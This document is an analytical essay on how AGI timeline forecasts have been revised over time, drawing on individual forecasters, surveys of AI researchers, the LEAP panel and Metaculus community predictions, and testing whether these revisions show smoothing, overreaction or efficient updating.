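In April 2026, one forecaster charted the AGI timelines of people who had published at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier, with exceptions such as the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved their dates later, and only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their forecast, including the chart's author, moved it earlier.

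The author warned that people defined AGI differently, and that the same person sometimes changed definitions between forecasts. A "superhuman coder" and an AI that can do 99% of remote work could both count as AGI. To make the chart readable, the author also grouped the forecasts into four dates and guessed at 80% ranges for people who had given a different range.

If ten forecasters all move their timelines earlier in the same month, that is little help in predicting which way they will move next. The group in the chart moved earlier overall, then later, then earlier again, so someone who extrapolated its last move would have been wrong at both reversals.

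The author nevertheless took the other forecasters' revisions as a reason to revise immediately. This makes sense if those forecasters tend to smooth their revisions, because more in the same direction should follow. If their new dates already fully reflect the news, adopting those dates may be sensible, but extrapolating the change would count the news twice.

### Common news, copying and a shared model

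One explanation for the shared reversals is that everyone saw the same evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland both used METR's time horizons in April. They had also compared real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario themselves. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July a preliminary analysis had raised this to about 75%.

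Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who updated towards faster AI progress because of how AI performed on software tasks that take little effort or money to check. The forecaster had expected AI's time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about 20 times as long.

Forecasters have also influenced each other. Kokotajlo's move to 2028 followed an argument that Lifland had helped develop. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated from surveys of Anthropic's staff that the speed-up from AI coding tools was doubling about every 3.5 months, after adjusting for one unusually strong model. Lifland and colleagues report that he settled on five months instead, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Lifland thinks an update by the researcher Ajeya Cotra may have contributed to his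 own change to 2038. Taking other people's views into account can be rational, but two revisions may then reflect only one person's evidence.

If one forecaster copies another after a delay, the leader's date should help predict the follower's revisions. Lifland's first five revisions fit this pattern, as they all moved towards Kokotajlo's earlier date, but the next two moved away from it. Lifland also had a reason to discount short timelines in 2021, since he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards them or had entered the field because they already believed in them. Gradually dropping that discount would look like smoothing, even if he never consciously averaged his new view with his old one.

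The pair's medians were about three years apart in April 2025 and four years apart the following January. Readers have asked why two people who share so much evidence can't persuade each other. Replying to a similar question, the AI Futures Project cited different parameter choices and what it called a "pure vibes-level difference" about how quickly coding agents would improve.

A change to a shared model can move both forecasts at once. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. Lifland drew on early results from this model when he moved his forecast to 2035. Such a revision reflects a change in the forecasters' methods more than new evidence about AI. Both forecasts should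 improve if the new model corrects a real error, but they would become less accurate if it contains an error of its own.

The authors have also considered the opposite risk, that their existing views might shape the model. In August, Kokotajlo got similar dates from three ways of forecasting the Automated Coder, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. According to a note to the same update, the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, although Lifland had seen the results of a simpler version of the model before setting some of his. If their earlier forecasts influenced these choices, the agreement between the methods would partly reflect anchoring.

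### The revisions of November 2026

In August, a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the forecasts. The reply was that it hadn't, because the group already expected a stronger model every few months and tried to account for this in its dates. Carlsmith's worrier should likewise have accounted for GPT-6 in advance.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a large speed-up by that date was below 4% in Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the most aggressive in the group. Lifland and colleagues then re-ran their model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. The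 median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in these futures was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

All the authors now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, compared with Kokotajlo's 23% in August.

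A revision this large can still be consistent with a martingale. Suppose Kokotajlo had expected, with 4% probability, news that would raise the 23% to 50%. The other possibilities would then only need to lower it by 1.1 points on average:

$$0.04 \times 50\% + 0.96 \times 21.9\% \approx 23\%$$

This shows that a coherent forecaster could have made the revision, but not that 4% was a sensible estimate. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks many people should have updated months earlier, without needing METR's confirmation, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that most forecasters had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months, though either surprising news or slow updating could explain this.

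In April, the AI Futures Project noted that some company researchers it respected expected automated AI research sooner than it did, but it gave their claims little weight because many other researchers disagreed. The dispute is about how much weight those claims deserved, which a test of weak efficiency can't settle.

Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now going too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The METR report prompted many of the November revisions. Headlines like that of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), which reports experts saying that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year", should therefore not count as a separate confirmation for each expert. On 2 December, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) still referred readers to the November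 forecasts. If the forecasters overreacted in November, their next revisions should tend to lower the probability of TED-AI before 2028 by more than the passing of time would. If they are still catching up, it should tend to rise.

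## What repeated surveys of AI progress show

Kokotajlo and Lifland have each made only a few usable revisions. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of people, but most organisers question a new sample each time, so they don't record how any one person's forecast changed, and the average can change just because different people answered.

Suppose half of a survey's respondents expect a milestone in 2040 and the other half expect it in 2070, for an average of 2055. If three quarters of the next round's respondents are from the 2040 group, the average drops to 2047.5, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this problem by surveying the same people each time, known as a panel. They can at best estimate the average revision from new samples, and only if both samples represent the same population. To find out whether one revision predicts the next, they need at least three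 answers from the same person.

### New samples of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported the next two. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also estimated the date of "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation.

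| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier and then 13 years earlier, which looks like smoothing. The forecast date for full automation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, which looks like overreaction followed by a correction. Both come from the same surveys, so a tester's conclusion would depend on which question they picked.

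Almost none of these changes come from the same people revising their forecasts. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that only about 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. The 2023 round added researchers from four more conferences and journals, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences, 58% of the total, had very similar opinions to the full sample. The new venues therefore don't explain the 13-year shift. Other changes in who responded are harder to rule out. For example, in all three rounds, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America, so a change in the proportions of these groups would move the date.

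OpenAI released ChatGPT between the second and third rounds, so a large change in the forecasts would not have been surprising. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the shift to 2047 reflects real progress or an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 answer, 24 years away, fits that habit, but the earlier answers, 45 and 37 years away, do not.

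### Ten years from now

This kind of habit is easier to see in the shorter-term questions. Respondents also predicted when AI would be able to do specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander compared the median dates for 32 tasks in 2016 and 2022. The dates would have moved six years later if respondents had always named the same distance into the future, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates. The median change was three years later.

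An efficient forecaster can also produce this kind of drift. If a milestone has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, its expected date stays the same number of years away. But the answers cluster suspiciously on round numbers. In Alexander's tables, 15 of the 32 dates from 2016 were exactly ten years away, and 22 of the 32 from 2022 were exactly five or ten years away. The questions may have encouraged this, since half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

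"Ten years from now" is an anchor that moves with the calendar. In Nordhaus's revision regression, it would show up as a positive intercept.

Some of the 2022 answers can't be explained by a hazard rate. An AI program had beaten leading poker players in 2019, and the judges counted this as achieving the poker milestone. AI Impacts kept the question so that the two surveys would match, and the median respondent in 2022 expected the milestone in 2027. Respondents may not have heard about the 2019 result, or they may have assumed that the question meant something harder.

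Some dates moved earlier. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to prove publishable mathematical theorems in 2066, and those in 2022 expected it in 2037. Between the same two surveys, the expected date for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, moved from 2051 to 2027. Between 2022 and 2023, dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, and the average change was one year earlier.

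### The effect of wording

The two questions about human-level performance describe nearly the same event, yet in 2023 the answers were about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues aren't sure why. People who answered about full automation had first considered particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and had named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Unlike the other group, they were not told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

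Even for a single milestone, answers depend on the form of the question. In 2023, some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for particular years, which implied 34 years. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. But Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each form to half of the respondents in both rounds, so the forms can't easily explain the shift. Even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined answer of 37 years in 2022.

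The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Anyone comparing rounds should recalculate all of them in the same way.

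### Following the same people

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, should make it possible to study individual revisions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP surveys its members every month about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The panel includes experts such as computer scientists, economists and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, as well as about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

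Most waves ask new questions. The first repeated question came in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes. Panelists again gave probabilities for how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 the technology of a century, such as electricity, and Level 9 the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives the person's expected level. These are the averages for people who answered both times:

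| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Average revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Participants changed their answers in both directions, with 15% moving up by more than one level and 11% moving down by more than one. Surveying new people in each wave would have shown the small average rise but not these large revisions, which mostly cancelled out.

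An expected level is an average, so an efficient forecaster's revisions to it should average zero. But the rise doesn't show that the panel was inefficient in 2025, because the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice all lived through the same nine months. If AI progressed faster than anyone could have foreseen, nearly all of them should have raised their forecasts. A standard error that treats them as independent would make the rise look like strong evidence of bias when it might reflect only one surprise.

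Superforecasters started lower and moved further, which narrowed the gap with the experts from 0.36 levels to 0.17. They may have been slower to take AI seriously, or they may have moved towards the experts after the Institute published the first results. Two answers are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Two answers per person give only one revision each. Researchers could test whether that revision depends on the person's starting level, but reporting noise would distort the result because accidentally low first answers tend to rise. If the Institute asks the question a third time, researchers can check whether people who moved up more than the panel average do so again. Comparing people with the average removes most of the effect of shared news, but people who react strongly to news would still move further than average both times if both periods brought news in the same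 direction. A fourth answer would let researchers compare the first and third revisions, which share no reporting errors.

The panel's probabilities for each level would also allow the movement test, for example on each person's probability for Level 9 or higher.

Panels must keep their questions fixed as well as their members. In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Because that date is conditional, the unconditional median is later. It falls where the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. The experts' conditional chance was 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median would be around 2057 or 2058. If the 80% later rose to 95%, the unconditional median would come several years earlier even if the published 2050 stayed the same.

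Questions that panelists settle by their own later judgement can also confuse readers. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after readers found an error in how it had presented one such question, according to the comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### Errors that keep the same sign

Researchers don't need repeated answers to test resolved forecasts, because each error serves as a final revision. If forecasters know how the last round turned out before they start the next, its errors should not predict the new ones:

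$$e_k = y_k - f_k, \qquad E[e_{k+1} \mid e_k] = 0$$

Here $f_k$ is a forecast in round $k$ and $y_k$ is the outcome. If AI progress beats the forecasts in every round, forecasters are probably learning too slowly. As with revisions, this inference requires rounds that don't overlap.

The 2016 researcher survey showed no consistent bias when Alexander scored it in 2023. Six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six were late. For the 2022 survey, he counted nine early and none late. The earliest median date in that survey was 2024, so in 2023 a milestone could only be early or still open, which makes the count weaker evidence of bias than it seems.

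The number of milestones achieved is more informative. Three of the nine had been achieved before the survey, so six of the 29 open milestones were achieved after it. If each of the 29 had a 10% chance of being achieved by then, we would expect about three, and there would be about a 6% chance of six or more if the milestones were independent. But they weren't independent, since ChatGPT achieved five of the six.

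The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered some of the same period, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to the scores that language models later achieved on three benchmarks. AI experts gave 21.4% for MATH (competition mathematics), 25% for MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and 43.5% for QuALITY (reading comprehension). Superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. But the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

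A later survey produced more accurate forecasts. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, many of them readers of the AI Digest newsletter, forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
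| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Four of the five results were above the forecast, but those for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were so close to it that the direction of the error means little. Respondents underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Some had expected AI companies not to report high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. Respondents also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

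Outdated information explains part of the revenue error. The survey form gave current revenue as $4.7 billion because it used an August figure for OpenAI, but the year-end total was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold that year.

In October 2026, Todd reviewed forecasts from several groups and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. In his own LEAP forecasts from August 2025, Todd predicted faster progress than most, but he expected a top score of only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and the best score had already reached 94% by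 September. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised AI researchers even more. In AI Impacts' next round, in December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026.

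### Slow learning or shared surprises

These results make slow learning plausible, but they include far fewer separate tests than questions. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the three benchmark results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If the benchmarks were independent, the chance of all three results would be their product, about 0.13%. If one breakthrough was enough to produce all three, the chance could be as high as 7.2%, the smallest of the three probabilities. For the AI experts, the same calculations give 2.3% and at most 21.4%. The right figure for each group is probably between these extremes, since a better language model tends to score higher on every benchmark.

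One round of forecasts a year since 2022 would give only four rounds. Even if every median forecast were unbiased, all four would miss in the same direction one time in eight. Actual rounds overlap, which makes this even more likely.

A sensible forecaster can also make many errors in the same direction within one round. In early 2025, Todd wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and often forecast something in between. This was reasonable if both outcomes were equally likely, but the faster trend continued, so almost every forecast was too low. An efficient forecaster would then give that trend more weight in the next round. Todd reports doing this by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards.

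The results also depend on which questions a survey asks. Survey organisers tend to pick benchmarks on which AI has room to improve, and companies often train their models to do well on famous ones. Results differed for questions about society, where Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by late 2026. In the older researcher surveys, the milestones that fell behind schedule included folding laundry and playing the video game Angry Birds. The same forecasters might have looked too optimistic if they had been asked more about household robots and less about mathematics tests.

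Scoring forecasts before their deadline adds another bias. The best score on a benchmark can only go up, so by October we may already know that a forecast for December is too low, but we can't yet know that it is too high. In LEAP's Wave 8, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. That forecast was almost certain to be too low by December, but it would have been too early to tell whether a forecast of 20 hours was too high. A fair score has to include both kinds of forecast.

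Finally, most of these people answered only once, so they had no earlier error of their own to learn from. Comparing different groups can also make it look as though forecasters changed their minds. The AI Digest respondents were unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, while most LEAP panelists, forecasting more than six months later, expected less than Todd's 32% by the end of 2026. Treating these forecasts as a series would make forecasters appear to have become more pessimistic while scores were rising.

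LEAP can provide a better test as its questions resolve. Researchers could check whether the panelists who underestimated the 2025 results were still too low in their next forecasts, made after they knew those results. We shouldn't assume they were, because forecasters don't always expect too little. Progress in 2025 was slower than in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, so its forecasters would have made their next predictions worse if they had simply expected faster progress.

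## What daily changes on forecasting platforms show

Survey rounds are months or years apart, but Metaculus users can revise a forecast at any time until the question closes. A question that stays open for a year can therefore have hundreds of daily changes, enough for the tests that a few survey rounds cannot support. But these are changes in the community prediction, which can move even when no user has revised a forecast.

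### From many forecasts to one number

For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus calculates a community prediction by taking the median of its users' current forecasts, giving newer forecasts more weight. Its help page illustrates this with three users and, for simplicity, no weights. Alex says 80% throughout. Bailey says 60% and withdraws after the third day. Cedar arrives on the second day and says 20%. The community prediction starts at 70%, then drops to 60% when Cedar joins and to 50% when Bailey leaves. It has fallen by 20 points, although none of the three changed their mind.

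The real weights favour newer forecasts strongly. Metaculus numbers the forecasts from the oldest to the newest and gives forecast number $k$ the weight

$$w_k \propto e^{\sqrt{k}}$$

The newest 13 forecasts carry just over half of the total weight when there are 100, as do the newest 60 or so when there are 1,900. On questions about dates, Metaculus uses the weights to combine users' probability distributions and takes the median of the result. It excludes bots' forecasts unless someone chooses to include them.

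Giving recent forecasts more weight makes the aggregate more accurate. In a comparison on 899 questions in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, this lowered the Brier score of the average forecast from 0.138 to 0.122.

It also limits the damage from outdated forecasts but does not remove it. Suppose 100 users have forecasts spread evenly between 70% and 90% when news arrives that should lower everyone's forecast by 60 points. Each day, five of them return to the site and lower their forecasts by the full 60 points. The others haven't looked at the question since the news arrived.

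| Days after the news | Average | Unweighted median | Median with Metaculus's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 77% | 79% | 77% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 72% |
| 3 | 71% | 78% | 27% |
| 6 | 62% | 76% | 22% |
| 12 | 44% | 27% | 20% |
| 20 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

All three aggregates keep falling after the first day, even though no further news arrives and every returning user updates perfectly. Metaculus's rule makes most of the change in three days, while the unweighted median takes eleven. On a quiet question with one returning user a day, even Metaculus's rule would take about two weeks.

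### The test of day-to-day momentum

Alexander suspected something like this when the Kyiv forecast kept falling in March 2022. He tentatively suggested that most users had forecast 80% early in the war, that events had since shown 10% to be closer, and that a few more people arrived each day to enter lower forecasts.

He contrasted the forecast with a share price, which would not fall for twenty days in a row because investors would notice the trend and bet on a further fall. Metaculus lacks this mechanism because its users don't buy shares or stake money, as its *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. A user who sees a trend can enter the final value immediately and score well, but this adds only one forecast to the median. Prediction markets should therefore show less momentum than Metaculus, though small errors can survive in markets too if correcting them isn't worth anyone's time. Betfair's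 slight excess movement doesn't show whether markets have less momentum, because excess movement is a different property.

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested Alexander's suspicion on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions by checking whether one day's change in the community prediction predicted the next day's change. The forecast tended to fall the day after a rise, which is the opposite of what he suspected.

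After looking for mistakes, the author concluded that noise was causing the reversals. Noise should matter less on questions with more forecasts, and reversals were indeed more likely on questions with few. Questions with the most forecasts had a slightly positive autocorrelation, which the author estimated by eye at about 0.1.

To see how long the momentum lasted, the author repeated the calculation over longer intervals and used a regression on the number of forecasters to estimate the result for a question with many of them. Forecasts showed slight momentum over one day and a slight reversal over two. The author considered this good news for Metaculus and admitted having to "torture the data" to find any momentum. The author also had little confidence that the result applied to any particular question.

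If noise is negligible on the busiest questions, an autocorrelation of 0.1 means that the aggregate leaves about a tenth of each needed update for the next day. That is much less smoothing than in the economic forecasts, though a day is also much shorter than a quarter. Some of the autocorrelation may instead come from approaching deadlines, which can produce the same pattern if the daily records leave out the final jump to the outcome.

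### What a daily test can miss

The negative result for smaller questions doesn't show that they respond quickly. If an aggregate keeps a weight $\lambda$ on its old value and the news has variance $\sigma_x^2$, smoothing alone gives its changes a variance of $v = \sigma_x^2(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. Adding independent daily errors with variance $\sigma_n^2$ gives

$$\text{autocorrelation} = \frac{\lambda v - \sigma_n^2}{v + 2\sigma_n^2}$$

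Suppose a typical day's news should move the forecast by 2 points, but the aggregate closes only half of the remaining gap each day. Without noise, the autocorrelation of daily changes is 0.5. If noise typically adds an error of 1 point, the autocorrelation is −0.1, so a very slow forecast would appear to overreact. With errors of 0.2 points, as might occur on a busy question, it is 0.44. Autocorrelation could therefore be higher on large questions than on small ones even if forecasts on both were equally slow to update.

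Errors of a percentage point or two are easy to find. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects forecasts from Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold, gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2039 and a 78% chance of arriving before 2040. For a single definition of AGI, the probability can't be lower for the later date.

A daily test is even less informative about changes that take months. If an aggregate reflected half of each piece of news immediately and then closed 1% of the remaining gap each day, it would need about 70 days to make up half of the initial shortfall. Its day-to-day autocorrelation would be only 0.015, too small to see on a chart, but the autocorrelation between successive three-month changes would be about 0.29. Metaculus could therefore have almost no daily momentum and still take most of a year to absorb an important development in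 AI.

### Two questions about AGI

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put the easier of Metaculus's two best-known AI questions to its users in January 2020. In August, Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, added the harder one. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the harder question requires a system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, and assemble a car from instructions. These are the community's median dates from the surviving records:

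| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| Mid-April 2022 | 2033 | – | Alexander |
| July 2022 | – | June 2036 | A Metaculus user |
| September 2022 | – | July 2043 | A Metaculus user |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
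| July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | Barnett |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| March 2026 | – | August 2032 | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |

The forecast date for general AI had been moving later throughout 2021, before its first large drop. One commentator placed the turning point around December 2021, before PaLM, Chinchilla or DALL-E 2 came out, and couldn't think of an event that would explain it. Another thought the data was too noisy to identify the month, and suggested that forecasters might have been reacting to early work on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning.

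Extrapolating either trend would have produced poor predictions. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* includes a straight line fitted to the forecast dates for general AI, which moved 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. In a fit to the forecasts from 2022 onwards, the dates moved 16 years earlier per year, which implied that AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023. Someone extrapolating the 2021 trend would have expected the dates to keep moving later.

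The size of these swings also explains why Yudkowsky's critics gave him so little credit for foreseeing a further drop. Anyone who expects volatility can predict that the forecast date will at some point move five years earlier and at some point move five years later. If the date follows a random walk and typically moves by two years in a month, it will take about six or seven months on average to fall five years below an earlier high, and just as long to rise five years above an earlier low. To show that they foresaw the direction, a forecaster would have to say what the forecast date would be on a particular day.

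### Separating news from the passing of time

Median arrival dates can drift even when forecasters make no mistakes, so it helps to convert them into the probability of arrival by a fixed date. Metaculus publishes the dates by which the community gives general AI a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving. Assuming a constant hazard rate between those dates, one can use each set of dates to estimate the chance of arrival by mid-April 2030.

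| When | Chance of general AI by mid-April 2030 |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | 50% |
| End of October 2025 | 34% |
| June 2026 | 33% |
| December 2026 | 50% |

The community lost 16 points of confidence in 2025 and regained them in the second half of 2026. Time passing without general AI would have lowered the initial 50% to about 43% by the end of October, so it explains less than half of the fall. Over the whole period, movement was about 0.05 and uncertainty reduction was zero. These figures come from only three changes on one question, so they are very weak evidence about whether the community overreacted.

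Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their forecasts to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026, and the crowd's reversal isn't independent of theirs. By December, the Metaculus page listed the AI Futures Project's November update among its "key factors."

The weakly general question shows why the raw dates can mislead. Between July 2025 and June 2026, its median moved almost 14 months later, even though the community appears to have become more confident about the pace of progress. In July 2025 the community gave a 25% chance of arrival by the end of that year, 50% by May 2027 and 75% by May 2030. Removing the part of this distribution that had passed by June 2026 moves the median to roughly March 2029. The actual median in June 2026 was June 2028, about nine months earlier.

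Outdated forecasts complicate this calculation because some users leave probability on dates that have already passed. In 2022, a user noticed that the community was giving a 4% chance that AGI had already been developed.

### New users and new readings

A crowd's forecast can move as much because its members change as because they revise their views. The Decoder reports that the weakly general question had about 20 forecasters at first and 747 by the spring of 2023. Its figure for early 2020 was 2050, while Alexander's history of the same question included a median of 2033 that year. With so few forecasters early on, a handful of new ones could have moved the date by that much.

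Because recent forecasts get more weight, new forecasters can shift the median even on large questions. The general AI question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,800 by October, and over that period its median date became more than three years later. If all 1,800 or so forecasts were still active, the newest 57 or so carried half of the weight. The roughly 300 new forecasters could therefore have caused the entire shift even if every earlier forecaster kept the same date. To check, a researcher would need the individual forecasts and would recalculate the median using only people who had forecast both before and after the shift.

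Users also disagree about what they are forecasting. Some take the term "general AI" in its everyday sense, while others forecast the question's exact conditions. In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick considered three of the four tests for weakly general AI passed, each by a different model (GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4), with only a classic Atari game left. The question requires one system to pass all four tests, but a user who relies on Mollick's count might expect it to resolve as soon as somebody tries the game. Four months later, the median forecast was still two years away, which may reflect doubts about whether anyone will run all the tests on one system.

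Administrators can also change how forecasters interpret a question. Metaculus may clarify an open question if doing so adds detail without substantially changing the meaning, and it is more willing to clarify soon after the question opens, when the effect on scores is small.

How a question defines AGI can change the forecast more than a year of news does. In June 2026, AI Digest listed a 55% chance of AGI before 2030, while Metaculus's distribution for its general AI question implied roughly 31% at about the same time.

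### Movement across thousands of questions

In March 2023, an analyst applied Augenblick and Rabin's movement test to 5,335 Metaculus questions, 199 of which were about AI. The analyst used only data from the second half of the time each question had been open, because early community predictions are based on few forecasts.

| Questions | Average movement | Average uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
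|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,335 | 0.0238 | 0.0191 | 25% |
| AI only, 199 | 0.0219 | 0.0144 | 52% |

The analyst could not reject the hypothesis that the updates were Bayesian, with average p-values of 0.43 for all questions and 0.41 for those on AI. This is only weak evidence that the updates were Bayesian, because the p-values came from separate tests of individual questions, few of which contain enough movement for a useful test, and averaging them doesn't add any power. Pooling the questions would add power. Total movement was about 127 across the full set and 4.4 across the AI questions, both above the minimum of 3 that Augenblick and Rabin recommend.

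A significant pooled result would still be hard to interpret, because the sample mixed probabilities with forecasts of dates and quantities, which the analyst had rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Movement and uncertainty reduction need not be equal for the rescaled forecasts. Noise could also explain the whole excess in both rows, since errors of less than one percentage point per update would be enough to produce it.

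Among 1,374 resolved yes-or-no questions, those whose forecasts moved more had worse Brier scores (correlation 0.26). As readers of the analysis pointed out, updating didn't necessarily make the forecasts worse. Surprising developments require large updates, and the forecasts made before them score badly.

### The record on resolved AI questions

The same analysis reported a Brier score of 0.237 for the community's AI forecasts, close to the 0.25 score from always forecasting 50%. Metaculus replied that the analysis covered only a small subset of its resolved AI questions, and it published its own results for all of them.

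| Forecast | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 questions about dates and quantities (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

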